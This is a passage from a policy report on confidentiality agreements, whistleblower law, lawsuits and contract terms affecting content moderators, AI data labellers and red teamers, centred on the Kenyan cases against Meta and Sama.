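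Confidentiality agreements may prohibit less than workers think. Meta and the moderators in Accra disagreed about what workers could tell their families, and both accounts could be true if managers enforced a stricter rule than the written one. African participants in GIZ's consultations said that managers often did this, reading confidentiality clauses as a ban on even informal talk about distress and discouraging workers from discussing traumatic material with colleagues.

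A better contract won't help if managers ignore it, so a buyer needs to know whether the problem is the contract or the managers. An outside interviewer can ask a few workers in private whether they may tell their doctor what was in a video, and compare their answers with the contract. If the contract allows it but most of them say no, the vendor needs to correct its managers and explain the rule again.

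Permission to discuss "general feelings" with a clinician isn't enough. A worker who keeps seeing a particular image has to be able to say what is in it. GIZ points out that a therapist may not understand this kind of trauma unless the worker can describe it in detail.

### Whether silence makes people ill

Gauthier and colleagues asked the 166 international moderators in their study how many people they had talked to about at least some aspect of the job. Each additional person was associated with a depression score about 0.4 points lower, on a questionnaire with a cut-off of 10. Among the 90 moderators with a qualifying trauma, each additional person was also associated with a PTSD score about 1.3 points lower, on a questionnaire with a cut-off of 27.5.

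A moderator who had told five more people than a colleague would therefore score about 2 points lower for depression and 7 points lower for PTSD, on average. The estimates are imprecise. For PTSD, the true difference for each additional person told could be from about 0.2 to 2.5 points.

We would expect this result if silence does harm. A person who can't talk about a disturbing video gets no comfort and may not hear from colleagues that nightmares are common. But people who are already depressed or traumatised often withdraw from others, so illness could cause silence instead, or each could make the other worse.

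Loneliness might also explain part of the link. A moderator with few friends has fewer people to tell, so the number of people told may partly measure isolation. Moderators who felt less connected to other people also had worse symptoms, but the researchers tested connectedness separately.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of NDAs either, because some people keep quiet from shame or to spare their families. Monsumi Murmu, in India, hid her job so that her family wouldn't make her quit.

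The researchers didn't find a clear link in their American sample. For PTSD, the estimated link was about as strong as in the international sample, but the estimate came from only 35 people and could easily be due to chance. For depression, the estimated link was almost exactly zero. The number of people told also didn't predict PTSD or depression symptoms three months later.

A vendor with several offices could introduce a narrower NDA at half of them, chosen at random, and compare how workers' symptoms change in the two groups over the next six months. A client shouldn't wait for the results before letting workers talk to their families, because the permission has almost no downside and workers who prefer not to talk don't have to.

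### Laws that can override an NDA

A contract can't cancel rights that the law doesn't let workers sign away. If a statute lets employees report unpaid wages, a clause that forbids such reports has no legal effect, even if the worker signed it. The table lists some of the main such laws. A buyer should have a local lawyer check their details and exceptions before relying on them.

| Place | What can override an NDA | An important gap |
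|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The constitution gives every worker the right to join a union. The Employment Act bars employers from dismissing someone for making a well-founded complaint or suing them. | The Employment Act protects employees, so freelancers have less to rely on. |
| India | The Contract Act voids agreements that conflict with public policy or completely block access to the courts. The law on child sexual offences requires anyone who knows of one to report it. | The national whistleblower act concerns public officials, not private employers. |
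| Philippines | The Labor Code bars employers from interfering with organising or punishing wage complaints. A 2018 safety law protects workers who report hazards to the authorities. | Most of these rights depend on having an employer. |
| Ghana | The Whistleblower Act voids employment terms that stop workers from reporting lawbreaking or dangers to health to approved recipients, such as the police or members of parliament. | Journalists are not approved recipients. |
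| European Union | The Whistleblower Directive protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and no agreement can remove its protection. The Pay Transparency Directive requires member states to ban pay-secrecy clauses. | The Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, which leave out most complaints about working conditions. |
| United States | The National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees discuss pay and conditions. Federal law also protects people from trade-secret claims if they report suspected crimes to officials or lawyers in confidence. | The National Labor Relations Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors. |

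In the United States, the Speak Out Act of 2022 also limits NDAs in sexual harassment cases. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee welcome it as a first step, but the Act wouldn't help a labeller who wants to talk about a distressing image.

These laws mostly protect reports of wrongdoing and efforts to improve working conditions. None of them spells out a general right to tell a spouse how the work is affecting you. A judge would be unlikely to punish someone for confiding in a doctor, but a frightened worker can't be expected to predict that or pay a lawyer to confirm it. The NDA should therefore say, in words the worker can understand, that these conversations are allowed.

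### Whether California's law protects vendors' staff

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person at the company who supervises the employee or can investigate. The law defines a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

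A red teamer's duties could fit that description, but most red teamers who work through vendors aren't the developer's employees. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, concludes that neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law covers contractors. A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Staff in Nairobi or Manila have an even weaker claim, because these protections apply only to employment contracts under California law.

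Legislators seem to have considered protecting contractors too. An earlier California Legislature analysis of the bill describes protections for "employees and contractors", while a later analysis mentions only employees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the final law for lacking comprehensive definitions of "employee" and "employer". Contractors could argue that the unclear definitions include them, but finding out in court whether they were allowed to speak would be slow and expensive.

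SB 53 also covers only a narrow range of dangers. A catastrophic risk has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The AI must also contribute in particular ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon. A labeller's PTSD or unpaid wages would not qualify, so extending the law to vendors' staff would help red teamers more than labellers.

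California's general whistleblower law covers more subjects. It protects a vendor's employees in California from retaliation if they report the vendor's lawbreaking to the government, although the maximum fine is only $10,000 per violation. LawAI notes that New York goes further by protecting contractors and covering reports of significant danger to even one person.

Anyone, including a freelancer abroad, can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 doesn't protect freelancers from losing work if they make such a report.

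Clients can fill much of this gap. SB 53 already requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, with monthly updates on the company's response. A developer could open the same channel to vendors' staff and freelancers, and promise in its contracts that nobody will lose work for using it.

### A narrow clause in plain words

The following clause would suit both labellers and red teamers. "We" means the vendor and the client, and both should sign it.

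1. You must keep four things secret: anything that could identify a user, our unpublished methods for detecting rule-breaking, our unreleased models, and ways to make a model cause harm that we haven't fixed. You must always protect users. Your other duties end when the information becomes public, we release the model or we fix the fault. They end two years after you leave at the latest, except for instructions that could help someone injure people.
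2. You may tell anyone about your pay, hours, targets, contract and working conditions. You may name your employer and the client, and say what kinds of material you see and how the work affects you.
3. You may give a doctor, therapist or other health worker any detail that your care requires, as long as you don't identify users. You may tell family and friends what you saw and how it affected you, without revealing anything listed in point 1.
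4. You may join or form a union and give it information about pay, safety and working conditions.
5. You may give a lawyer, court, regulator or the police any information, including secrets listed in point 1, to get advice, take part in a case, or report a crime or danger that you honestly suspect. You don't have to tell us first. Never copy illegal images; tell the police where to find them.
6. You may warn the public about a danger, but you must leave out users' identities and instructions for causing harm.
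7. We will not sue you, dismiss you, fine you or give you less work for doing anything that points 2 to 6 allow. If you reveal a secret by honest mistake, we will first ask you to correct it. This clause replaces any stricter rule you have signed, and it still applies if either of us closes or sells the business.

Many NDAs let workers speak only with the company's written permission. This clause grants that permission in advance, because a distressed worker may be afraid to ask and the company may no longer exist. Perrigo reported Sama's liquidation, which may leave its former staff unsure who could release them from an old NDA or whether a buyer could enforce it. Meta and OpenAI could help by publicly promising not to enforce any NDA against Sama's former workers for the kinds of speech listed above.

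The client should also sign the agreement, because most of the secrets belong to the client. A vendor's promise protects workers less if the client can still sue them or tell the vendor to remove them from a project.

Workers' organisations should comment on the draft. Kenya's Data Labelers Association has begun writing model contracts and codes of conduct, according to GIZ, and its members will notice ambiguities that a client's lawyers miss. Once the wording is final, the vendor should translate it into the languages its workers use and train supervisors with examples. Under SB 53, developers can choose to send covered employees a written notice each year and keep a record that they received it. A vendor could do the same for its staff, and a platform could show freelancers the clause before their first task.

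### Trying the clause on three cases

A labeller in Nairobi reads a real user's account of abusing a child and cannot sleep afterwards. She describes the passage to a psychiatrist and tells her husband what it was about. Point 3 allows both conversations, as long as she leaves out details that could identify the user. If she thinks a child is in danger, point 5 lets her give the user's details straight to the police, and a supervisor who tells her to wait for the client's approval is breaking the agreement.

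In Manila, five moderators compare payslips and find that two of them earn less for the same work. They send a union and a reporter a screenshot of their work screen, which shows a target of 40 seconds per item. The vendor complains that the target is a secret detection method. Point 2 lists targets among the things workers may discuss, so the complaint fails. But the screenshot also shows a user's name. The vendor can ask the moderators to have the picture deleted and send a cropped one, but it can't punish them for discussing their pay.

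The hardest case is a freelance red teamer who gets an unreleased model to give workable instructions for making a poison gas. She reports the problem through the platform, and two weeks later she learns that the client plans to release the model without fixing it. Point 5 lets her send the full prompts to a public authority in confidence. Under point 6, she can tell a reporter that the model has a serious weapons-related fault, but she can't share the prompts.

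The client may reply that it has added a safeguard she doesn't know about. She could be wrong, and a false alarm could damage the client's reputation. The clause still protects her if she honestly suspected a danger, because people outside the company can rarely be certain about its safeguards. The client can reduce the risk of a mistaken warning by answering her first report quickly.

SB 53 would probably give her no protection, because she is a contractor. Her discovery also wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, since nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived its developer. She would depend on point 7, which a platform could break by sending her fewer tasks, without openly dismissing her. An independent auditor should therefore be able to compare the work the platform offered her before and after her report.

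## Representation and legal liability

A red teamer who suspects that a platform has cut her tasks as punishment needs someone, usually a union or a lawyer, to take up her case. Moderators have tried both. They won a settlement from Facebook in the United States and better sick pay in Spain, and Kenyan judges have let them sue Meta. But by November 2026 no Kenyan court had decided whether Meta or Sama had done anything wrong.

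### Why organising has been hard

Under Kenyan law, an employer must bargain with a union once a simple majority of the eligible staff have joined it. Suppose a vendor has 200 moderators on six-month contracts, and 110 of them join. If 50 members leave when their contracts end and the vendor replaces them with newcomers who haven't joined, the union falls to 60 members and has to rebuild its majority, even though the vendor hasn't sacked anyone.

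A client can quickly undo a union's work by changing vendors. When Meta dropped Sama in 2023, the moderators lost the employer they had been trying to bargain with, and after the work later moved to Accra, no Kenyan union could represent the people doing it. A vendor also has limited room to negotiate, because the client sets the price and often the targets.

Some workers have a lot to lose by annoying a manager. Sama's staff feared being benched, and AlgorithmWatch reports that benched workers have to stay on call, which stops them from looking for another job. Migrants who have to leave Kenya after losing their jobs also lose access to the court where they are suing, according to a Kenyan news report cited by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

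Freelancers also have trouble finding each other. The platform knows who is working on a project, but the workers may not know any of their colleagues. In the United States, independent contractors who jointly demand a minimum price can also break competition law, which mostly exempts employees' unions but not groups of small businesses.

Kenyan judges made organising somewhat easier in 2026. One ruling gave outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace, as Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. In July the Court of Appeal held that employers can't use repeated short contracts to deny people the rights of permanent staff, according to Kamau's *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers* (2026). That case concerned Embu County staff, and a labeller would still have to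 show that several short projects added up to one continuing job.

### From Motaung's dismissal to a union

In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts at Sama, led more than 100 colleagues in trying to form a union. Sama fired him. In his dismissal letter, the company wrote that his actions had put its relationship with Facebook "at great risk", according to a TIME report excerpted by MediaWell. The letter is good evidence that Sama saw the organising as a threat to its contract, but it doesn't show that Facebook asked for the dismissal.

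Motaung told his story to TIME in February 2022 and sued both companies that May. Nothias, a New York University researcher who has followed the Kenyan cases, writes that a month later the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop him from talking to the press, and about 80 nonprofit organisations publicly supported him.

After Meta ended Sama's contract, moderators who applied to Majorel, the new vendor, said it had blacklisted them. NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators* describes messages in which Majorel's recruiters reportedly said not to hire people from Sama. Such messages would be much stronger evidence of a blacklist than unexplained rejections, but the court has not yet ruled on whether they prove one or who ordered it.

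On 1 May 2023, more than 150 workers in Nairobi voted to form the African Content Moderators Union, with help from Kenya's Communications Workers Union. Its founders included people who trained AI. Co-founder Richard Mathenge, who had worked at Sama for two years as a data annotator and team leader, wanted an umbrella body for moderators and other technology workers across Africa. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* lists demands including living wages, open recruitment, training and a role for unions in decisions.

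The union has given these workers a public voice, but no published agreement recognises it for collective bargaining with Sama, Majorel or Meta. An agreement with Sama would now cover almost no workers because the company is in liquidation.

Kenya's Data Labelers Association is a separate group. It has drafted model contracts and run a survey of pay and conditions, which WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) presents. The two groups cooperate. In August 2025 the association's president, Joan Kinyua, and a representative of the moderators, Naftali Wambalo, addressed journalists together, as a photograph in Nation's *Meta faces fresh storm as moderators complain over content from AI glasses* shows. Members can learn from the survey what others earn, but it doesn't oblige any employer to negotiate.

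In April 2025, unions from nine countries launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi, under UNI Global Union. The alliance has published protocols on issues such as exposure limits, quotas and counselling, but companies can ignore them. UNI had already signed a global agreement with Teleperformance in 2022, in which the company promised to respect workers' right to organise. Teleperformance later bought Majorel, so if the employer in Accra sacked people for trying to form a union, as alleged, the company's written promise was not kept there. A buyer whose vendor has signed such an agreement should ask whether the workers on its own project know about it.

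### What the Kenyan courts have and haven't decided

Motaung's petition accuses Meta and Sama of human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support, union busting and violations of workers' privacy and dignity. It also asks for an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*.

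Meta replied that a company registered in the United States and Ireland couldn't be tried in Kenya. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case, saying that would be premature (JURIST, *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue*, 2023). Nothias writes that Motaung's lawyers persuaded the judge partly by pointing out that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them.

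In March 2023, 183 of the moderators who were losing their jobs filed the second petition. Their number has since varied, reaching as high as 187. The petitioners allege unfair dismissal and blacklisting by Majorel. They also complain that they earned about $2.20 an hour while moderators in Europe and the United States got $18 to $20, and that their medical cover did not include proper psychiatric care, according to Muthoni. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims.

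In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya issued interim orders, which protect people's positions until a trial. He treated Meta as the moderators' true employer, partly because they worked on its software. He also froze the redundancies and ordered medical and psychological care. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) called the decision probably the first of its kind in the world. Meta's status as "true employer" is not settled law, because the ruling was provisional and another court later reviewed it, according to a notice on the official text, Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023).

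The two sides then had 21 days to mediate under a former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, but the talks failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of repeatedly asking for extensions. DW's *Kenya* reports that the talks collapsed over an offer the moderators considered too low, which is compatible with her account.

In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to keep the cases out of Kenyan courts. Meta had argued that it had no operations in Kenya, that the moderators weren't its employees and that Kenya's constitution didn't apply to foreign companies, according to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The judgment, published by Kenya Law as *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), dealt with appeals against two preliminary rulings. It established that the labour court can hear the cases, but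 did not decide the claims about trafficking, dismissals or PTSD.

| Date | What the court did | What it left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Kept Meta in Motaung's case | Whether Motaung's claims are true |
| June 2023 | Issued interim orders on jobs and medical care | Who finally counts as the employer |
| December 2023 | Refused to hold Meta in contempt | The moderators' underlying claims |
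| January 2024 | Let Motaung serve court papers on Meta abroad | The same |
| September 2024 | Confirmed that Kenyan courts can hear both cases | Fault, causation and compensation |
| February 2026 | Postponed two rulings due that day | The next steps towards trial |
| April 2026 | Ordered witnesses to face cross-examination | The date of the main hearing |

Justice Nduma Nderi postponed the February 2026 rulings without setting a new date. The moderators considered asking the chief justice to intervene, according to Capital News' *Kenya* (2026). The rulings were pretrial decisions, so they wouldn't have brought the moderators compensation even if issued on schedule.

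On 22 April the court moved the cases forward and summoned Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, for questioning about her sworn statement, which the moderators call misleading. They dispute her claims that Meta had no part in hiring or firing them and that its review system lacked surveillance features. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that witnesses for Sama and the workplace safety authorities must also face questions, and that Sama failed to get Motaung's amended petition dismissed. Five days later, a summary on Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) said the court had "ruled in favour" of 187 moderators. This was almost certainly the same procedural ruling, but someone who read only the summary could easily think the moderators had won their cases.

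A third case concerns the harm that Facebook posts may have done in Ethiopia's civil war. Relatives and researchers, not moderators, brought it, but one of their demands is that Meta employ enough moderators who know the right languages. The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

In the same month, Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* described more than 100 former workers still seeking accountability. If the court ultimately rules that only Sama employed the moderators, they could win their case but collect very little, because people with claims against a company in liquidation usually have to wait to be paid alongside its other creditors.

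Ghana's moderators are further behind in taking legal action. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ghana* describes a lawsuit that Foxglove was still preparing in April 2025.

### The smart-glasses suit

In August 2026, another 30 workers sued Meta and Sama over work that included training AI. Workers in Nairobi labelled video recorded by the camera glasses that Meta sells under the Ray-Ban brand. One worker, whom the court papers call MAE, says his job was to classify, transcribe and label images and audio. He says that everything on his screen was sexual on his first day of tasks, and that in a later project with the glasses he saw bombings, gunfights and strangling in real time.

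According to Muthoni's account of the court papers, MAE protested that this wasn't in his job description, and Sama gave him an NDA to sign. The NDA had no end date, and the workers want the court to void it. They have also filed an exit form that forbids departing staff to discuss the company for five years, and a March 2026 message telling staff to refer journalists to their manager. These documents are stronger evidence than recollection, but Sama can still argue that video from inside people's homes needs strict confidentiality.

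Other parts of the claim need checking. A second worker, DHM, says Sama lengthened shifts from eight hours to nine in June 2026, two months after it announced the redundancies. The schedules he filed describe an earlier change, in January. The working day went from seven hours, with 46 minutes of break and 28 minutes for wellbeing, to eight hours and 26 minutes, with a 30-minute break. The amount claimed is also unclear, because Muthoni reports both a total of 3.6 billion shillings and 100 million for each worker, which would come to 3 billion for 30 workers.

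The workers link their dismissal to the publicity about the glasses. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after their accounts appeared, and this led to Sama's redundancies of April 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Meta's creepiest lawsuit in recent years*. Meta said Sama had not met its standards. Sama said it had met all of them and that Meta had never told it otherwise. A Kenyan workers' organisation believes Meta wanted to silence the staff. The timing fits that belief, but it would also fit if Meta was embarrassed by the leak and blamed Sama. Quality reports from before the leak would help settle the matter, because they should show any real failure to meet the standards.

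Kenya's data protection authority has opened an investigation, and *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate American privacy suit over the footage. A finding that Meta mishandled the privacy of the people in the videos would not automatically compensate the workers who had to watch them.

### Money in California and sick pay in Barcelona

The largest payment to moderators so far came from a settlement without a trial. Selena Scola, who had reviewed Facebook posts in California through a staffing firm, sued Facebook in 2018, alleging that it had failed to provide a safe workplace. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to about 11,250 current and former moderators in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida.

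The Facebook settlement averaged about $4,600 a person before legal fees. Every moderator it covered could claim at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis such as PTSD could claim more for treatment and up to $50,000 in damages. Facebook also agreed to have its vendors provide counselling from licensed clinicians and tools such as options to mute sound and view material in greyscale. Moderators in Nairobi and Manila got nothing, although some had reviewed the same kinds of material for the same company. A settlement also sets no legal precedent, so the next group of workers has to argue the case from the beginning.

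Moderators in Spain used the social security system. In January 2024 a Barcelona labour court decided that the mental illness of a young Brazilian moderator was work-related. He had reviewed Facebook and Instagram content at CCC Barcelona Digital Services, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm Telus. This classification normally gives a sick worker 75% of the reference wage from the day after the leave begins, compared with a statutory 60% from the fourth day for an ordinary illness.

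The worker didn't have to prove that his employer was negligent, which makes this route much easier than a lawsuit. But he did have to show that work alone had caused his illness, which is hard for anyone who has had depression before or has a second job. The ruling also doesn't establish that the employer was at fault. If a Spanish employer has broken safety rules, a separate procedure can increase the worker's benefits by 30% to 50%, paid by the employer.

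### When the client replaces the team

Moderators in Barcelona won recognition of their illnesses but later lost their jobs, when Telus made 2,062 people redundant in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. The main unions agreed to the redundancy package, but a smaller union, FIST, took Telus and Meta to court. At the trial in September 2026, FIST called the layoffs retaliation and asked the judges to have the staff rehired, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

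FIST says more than half of these workers had started legal action over pay that varied with their language and origin, and others had complained of psychological harm. Meta and Telus say the layoffs were for economic reasons, and Meta's lawyer called its relationship with the vendor "purely commercial". FIST's case is difficult because the layoffs covered people who hadn't sued as well as people who had, so it needs evidence that the lawsuits influenced Meta's decision to leave Barcelona. The court gave no date for its judgment. A ruling for FIST would matter to other vendors' staff because it would mean a client can't always escape a dispute by cancelling the contract.

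TikTok employs many of its moderators directly, and they have lost jobs to automation too. In August 2025 it announced plans to cut hundreds of moderators in London, shortly before a planned vote on union recognition. Former staff are challenging the cuts, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. The company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. That leaves up to 5.6 million that the automated systems didn't catch first. These figures exclude videos that people reviewed and left up, so they don't measure how much human work has disappeared.

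Labelling jobs are also vulnerable to these cuts, since most of the roles at risk at Covalen in Dublin were in AI annotation. Workers who train an automated system have good reason to negotiate severance pay before it is finished, while the client still needs them.

### Whether these routes work for AI data workers

The argument in Kenya that Meta was the real employer depends on control over the work, and it fits some AI labelling well. In Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, a Sama worker says that on Meta's AI projects everything ran on Meta's software and Sama only tracked the time. A client that sends a vendor a spreadsheet and gets it back with labels has much less control. A buyer might therefore stay out of the vendor's affairs to reduce its legal risk, but then it couldn't limit workers' exposure to harmful material or check their wages, and they would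 be less safe.

American law can give workers a reason not to claim that an AI company is their employer. Employees usually can't sue their own employer for negligence, because workers' compensation insurance covers them instead. Scola could sue Facebook because it was her employer's client. A labeller who persuades a court that an AI company is her real employer may lose the right to sue it for negligence. In California, workers' compensation for a purely psychiatric injury normally requires proof that work was the main cause and six months with the employer, which is longer than many labelling projects last.

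For freelancers, the first obstacle is often an arbitration clause they accepted when they opened their account. The clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, usually one worker at a time, and American courts generally enforce it. Few lawyers will take on a single claim for lost wages. Workers can sometimes use the clause to put pressure on the company by filing together. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery firm DoorDash to arbitrate about 5,000 couriers' claims, which meant millions of dollars in fees for the company.

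In January 2025, a group of contractors sued Scale AI and related firms in federal court in California over the psychological risks of AI work. In the proposed class action, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, they allege that they had to write and review material about suicide, violence and child abuse without proper warnings or care, and that some developed PTSD. They asked for damages, medical monitoring and safety standards. Scale AI said it followed the law and had safeguards, including advance notice and the right to opt out. In other suits, plaintiffs claim that Scale AI and Surge AI wrongly treated workers as contractors. Workers could win back pay in those cases without the court deciding whether the work made anyone ill.

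A worker who sues the right defendant must still prove what caused the illness. Suppose a freelancer who is going through a divorce reads 600 severe items on one platform, 300 on a second and 100 on a third, and then develops depression. Each platform can argue that the other two, or the divorce, caused it. English judges faced a similar problem with workers who developed cancer after breathing asbestos at several jobs. In 2002 they let such workers claim without proving which employer's fibres had caused the cancer, but later courts have kept the exception narrow. A judge may be unwilling to extend it to depression, which has many ordinary causes.

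In *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), Australia's High Court restored an award of A$435,000 to a prosecution lawyer who had developed PTSD from sexual offence cases, many involving children. Her employer had seen signs that the work was harming her, and the trial judge had found that she would have accepted a transfer if offered one. A labeller could make a similar argument if she had a dated request for milder work and a log of what she saw afterwards. But the platform holds the log, and she may lose access to it when her account closes.

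| Route | Labeller in an outsourcing office | Freelancer on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Suing the client as the real employer | Plausible where the client's software and targets govern the work; no final Kenyan ruling | Has to prove employment by someone first |
| Suing for negligence in the United States | Better against the client than against the vendor | An arbitration clause may keep the claim out of court |
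| Claiming sick pay for a work injury | Works without proof of fault where the law covers mental illness | Often no cover |
| Winning union recognition | Possible if a majority joins and stays | No obvious employer to bargain with |

### International and supply-chain law

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has been drafting the first global standard for platform work. In June 2025 its members chose a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. Under the ILO's usual rule, a convention takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, and only in countries that have ratified it. A convention finished in June 2026 therefore could not bind any country before 2027.

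The European Union's Platform Work Directive will help some freelancers sooner. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. When the facts suggest that a platform controls a worker, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact each other, which helps freelancers who never meet. But the directive covers only work done inside the EU, so it does not protect a labeller in Nairobi, even if the platform is European.

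The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies, including some from outside the EU, to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and deal with them. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, delay its start to 2029, and drop an EU-wide right for victims to sue. For companies from outside the EU, only turnover within the EU counts. Meta is easily large enough to be covered, but many AI start-ups aren't.

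France already has a stronger law, passed in 2017, that requires very large French companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses at their subsidiaries and suppliers. People who suffer harm can sue a company that fails to do so. Teleperformance is French, so moderators in Accra may have a claim in Paris as well as in Ghana. They would have to show that a weakness in the company's plan contributed to their injuries.

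Kenya's government wants more outsourcing, which affects its attitude to these lawsuits. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services and favours companies like Sama and Teleperformance, according to Fairwork (2025). Gathimba argues that the government has in effect taken Meta's side. A bill that the Senate's majority leader introduced in 2024 would have made outsourced workers bring their claims against the vendor instead of the client. Supporters of such a rule can fairly argue that clients will go elsewhere if every contract carries a risk of litigation. But Sama's liquidation shows that workers could be left with claims only against a vendor that is being wound up. The moderators' petitions also rely on constitutional rights, which an ordinary statute can't simply remove. A buyer should ask a Kenyan lawyer where the bill stands and, whatever the answer, accept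 liability by contract.

### What to put in the contract

The clothing industry offers a good model for buyers of labelling work. After the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands signed a binding safety agreement with unions, including UNI. The agreement provided for independent inspectors and let the unions take a brand to arbitration for breaking its promises. One brand paid $2.3 million in 2018 to settle such a case. The important feature for labelling is that the workers' representatives could enforce the agreement against the client.

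Workers may be unable to enforce an ordinary contract between a client and a vendor, because in many countries people can't enforce a contract they didn't sign. The client should therefore sign a short guarantee to each worker or to a union, promising to pay wages and injury compensation if the vendor doesn't. The two companies can settle their shares later. The client should also accept the jurisdiction of the courts in the country where the work takes place and name a local address for legal papers. Motaung waited until January 2024, 20 months after he sued, for permission to serve Meta abroad. Arbitration should be available only if the worker chooses it after a dispute has begun.

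Union access has to continue through staff turnover and a change of vendor. The contract can let organisers meet workers for an hour of paid time each month with no manager present, and require a private message channel for freelancers. The vendor should recognise any union that a majority of workers joins. If the client changes vendors, the new vendor should be required to offer jobs to the existing team before recruiting anyone else, and to keep the union agreement in force. This clause would make a blacklist like the one alleged at Majorel a breach of contract. If the client moves the work to another country, the team can't easily follow, so the client should pay severance on top of the notice period.

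An independent trustee should hold the injury fund, so that neither the vendor's creditors nor the client can reach it. For example, 40 labellers who earn $300 a month cost $144,000 a year in wages. If four become too ill to work for six months and each needs $1,000 of treatment, the fund pays $11,200 in wages and treatment, about 8% of the annual wage bill. Nobody knows the true rate of illness, so the client should pay in more than that and take back whatever is left when the aftercare period ends. A worker should qualify when an independent clinician finds that the labelling contributed substantially to her illness. She shouldn't have to prove negligence, rule out every other cause or give up her right to sue, although a court could deduct the payment from any damages.

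For people who work on several platforms, each client should pay in proportion to the number of severe items in its own log. Workers should get a monthly copy of their exposure record, with dates, categories and counts but no user data. The record costs almost nothing to produce and would give freelancers on multiple platforms evidence they don't have.

The clause on independent inspection is the easiest of these to weaken. Sama refused Fairwork's researchers a site visit, so the contract should treat refusing an inspection as a breach. The client and the workers' representatives should choose the inspector together. The inspector should arrive unannounced, compare the software logs with the payslips, interview workers away from the office and publish the findings without naming the workers. The client should also let the inspector read its messages to the vendor, because the client may have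 ordered the vendor to speed up the queue.
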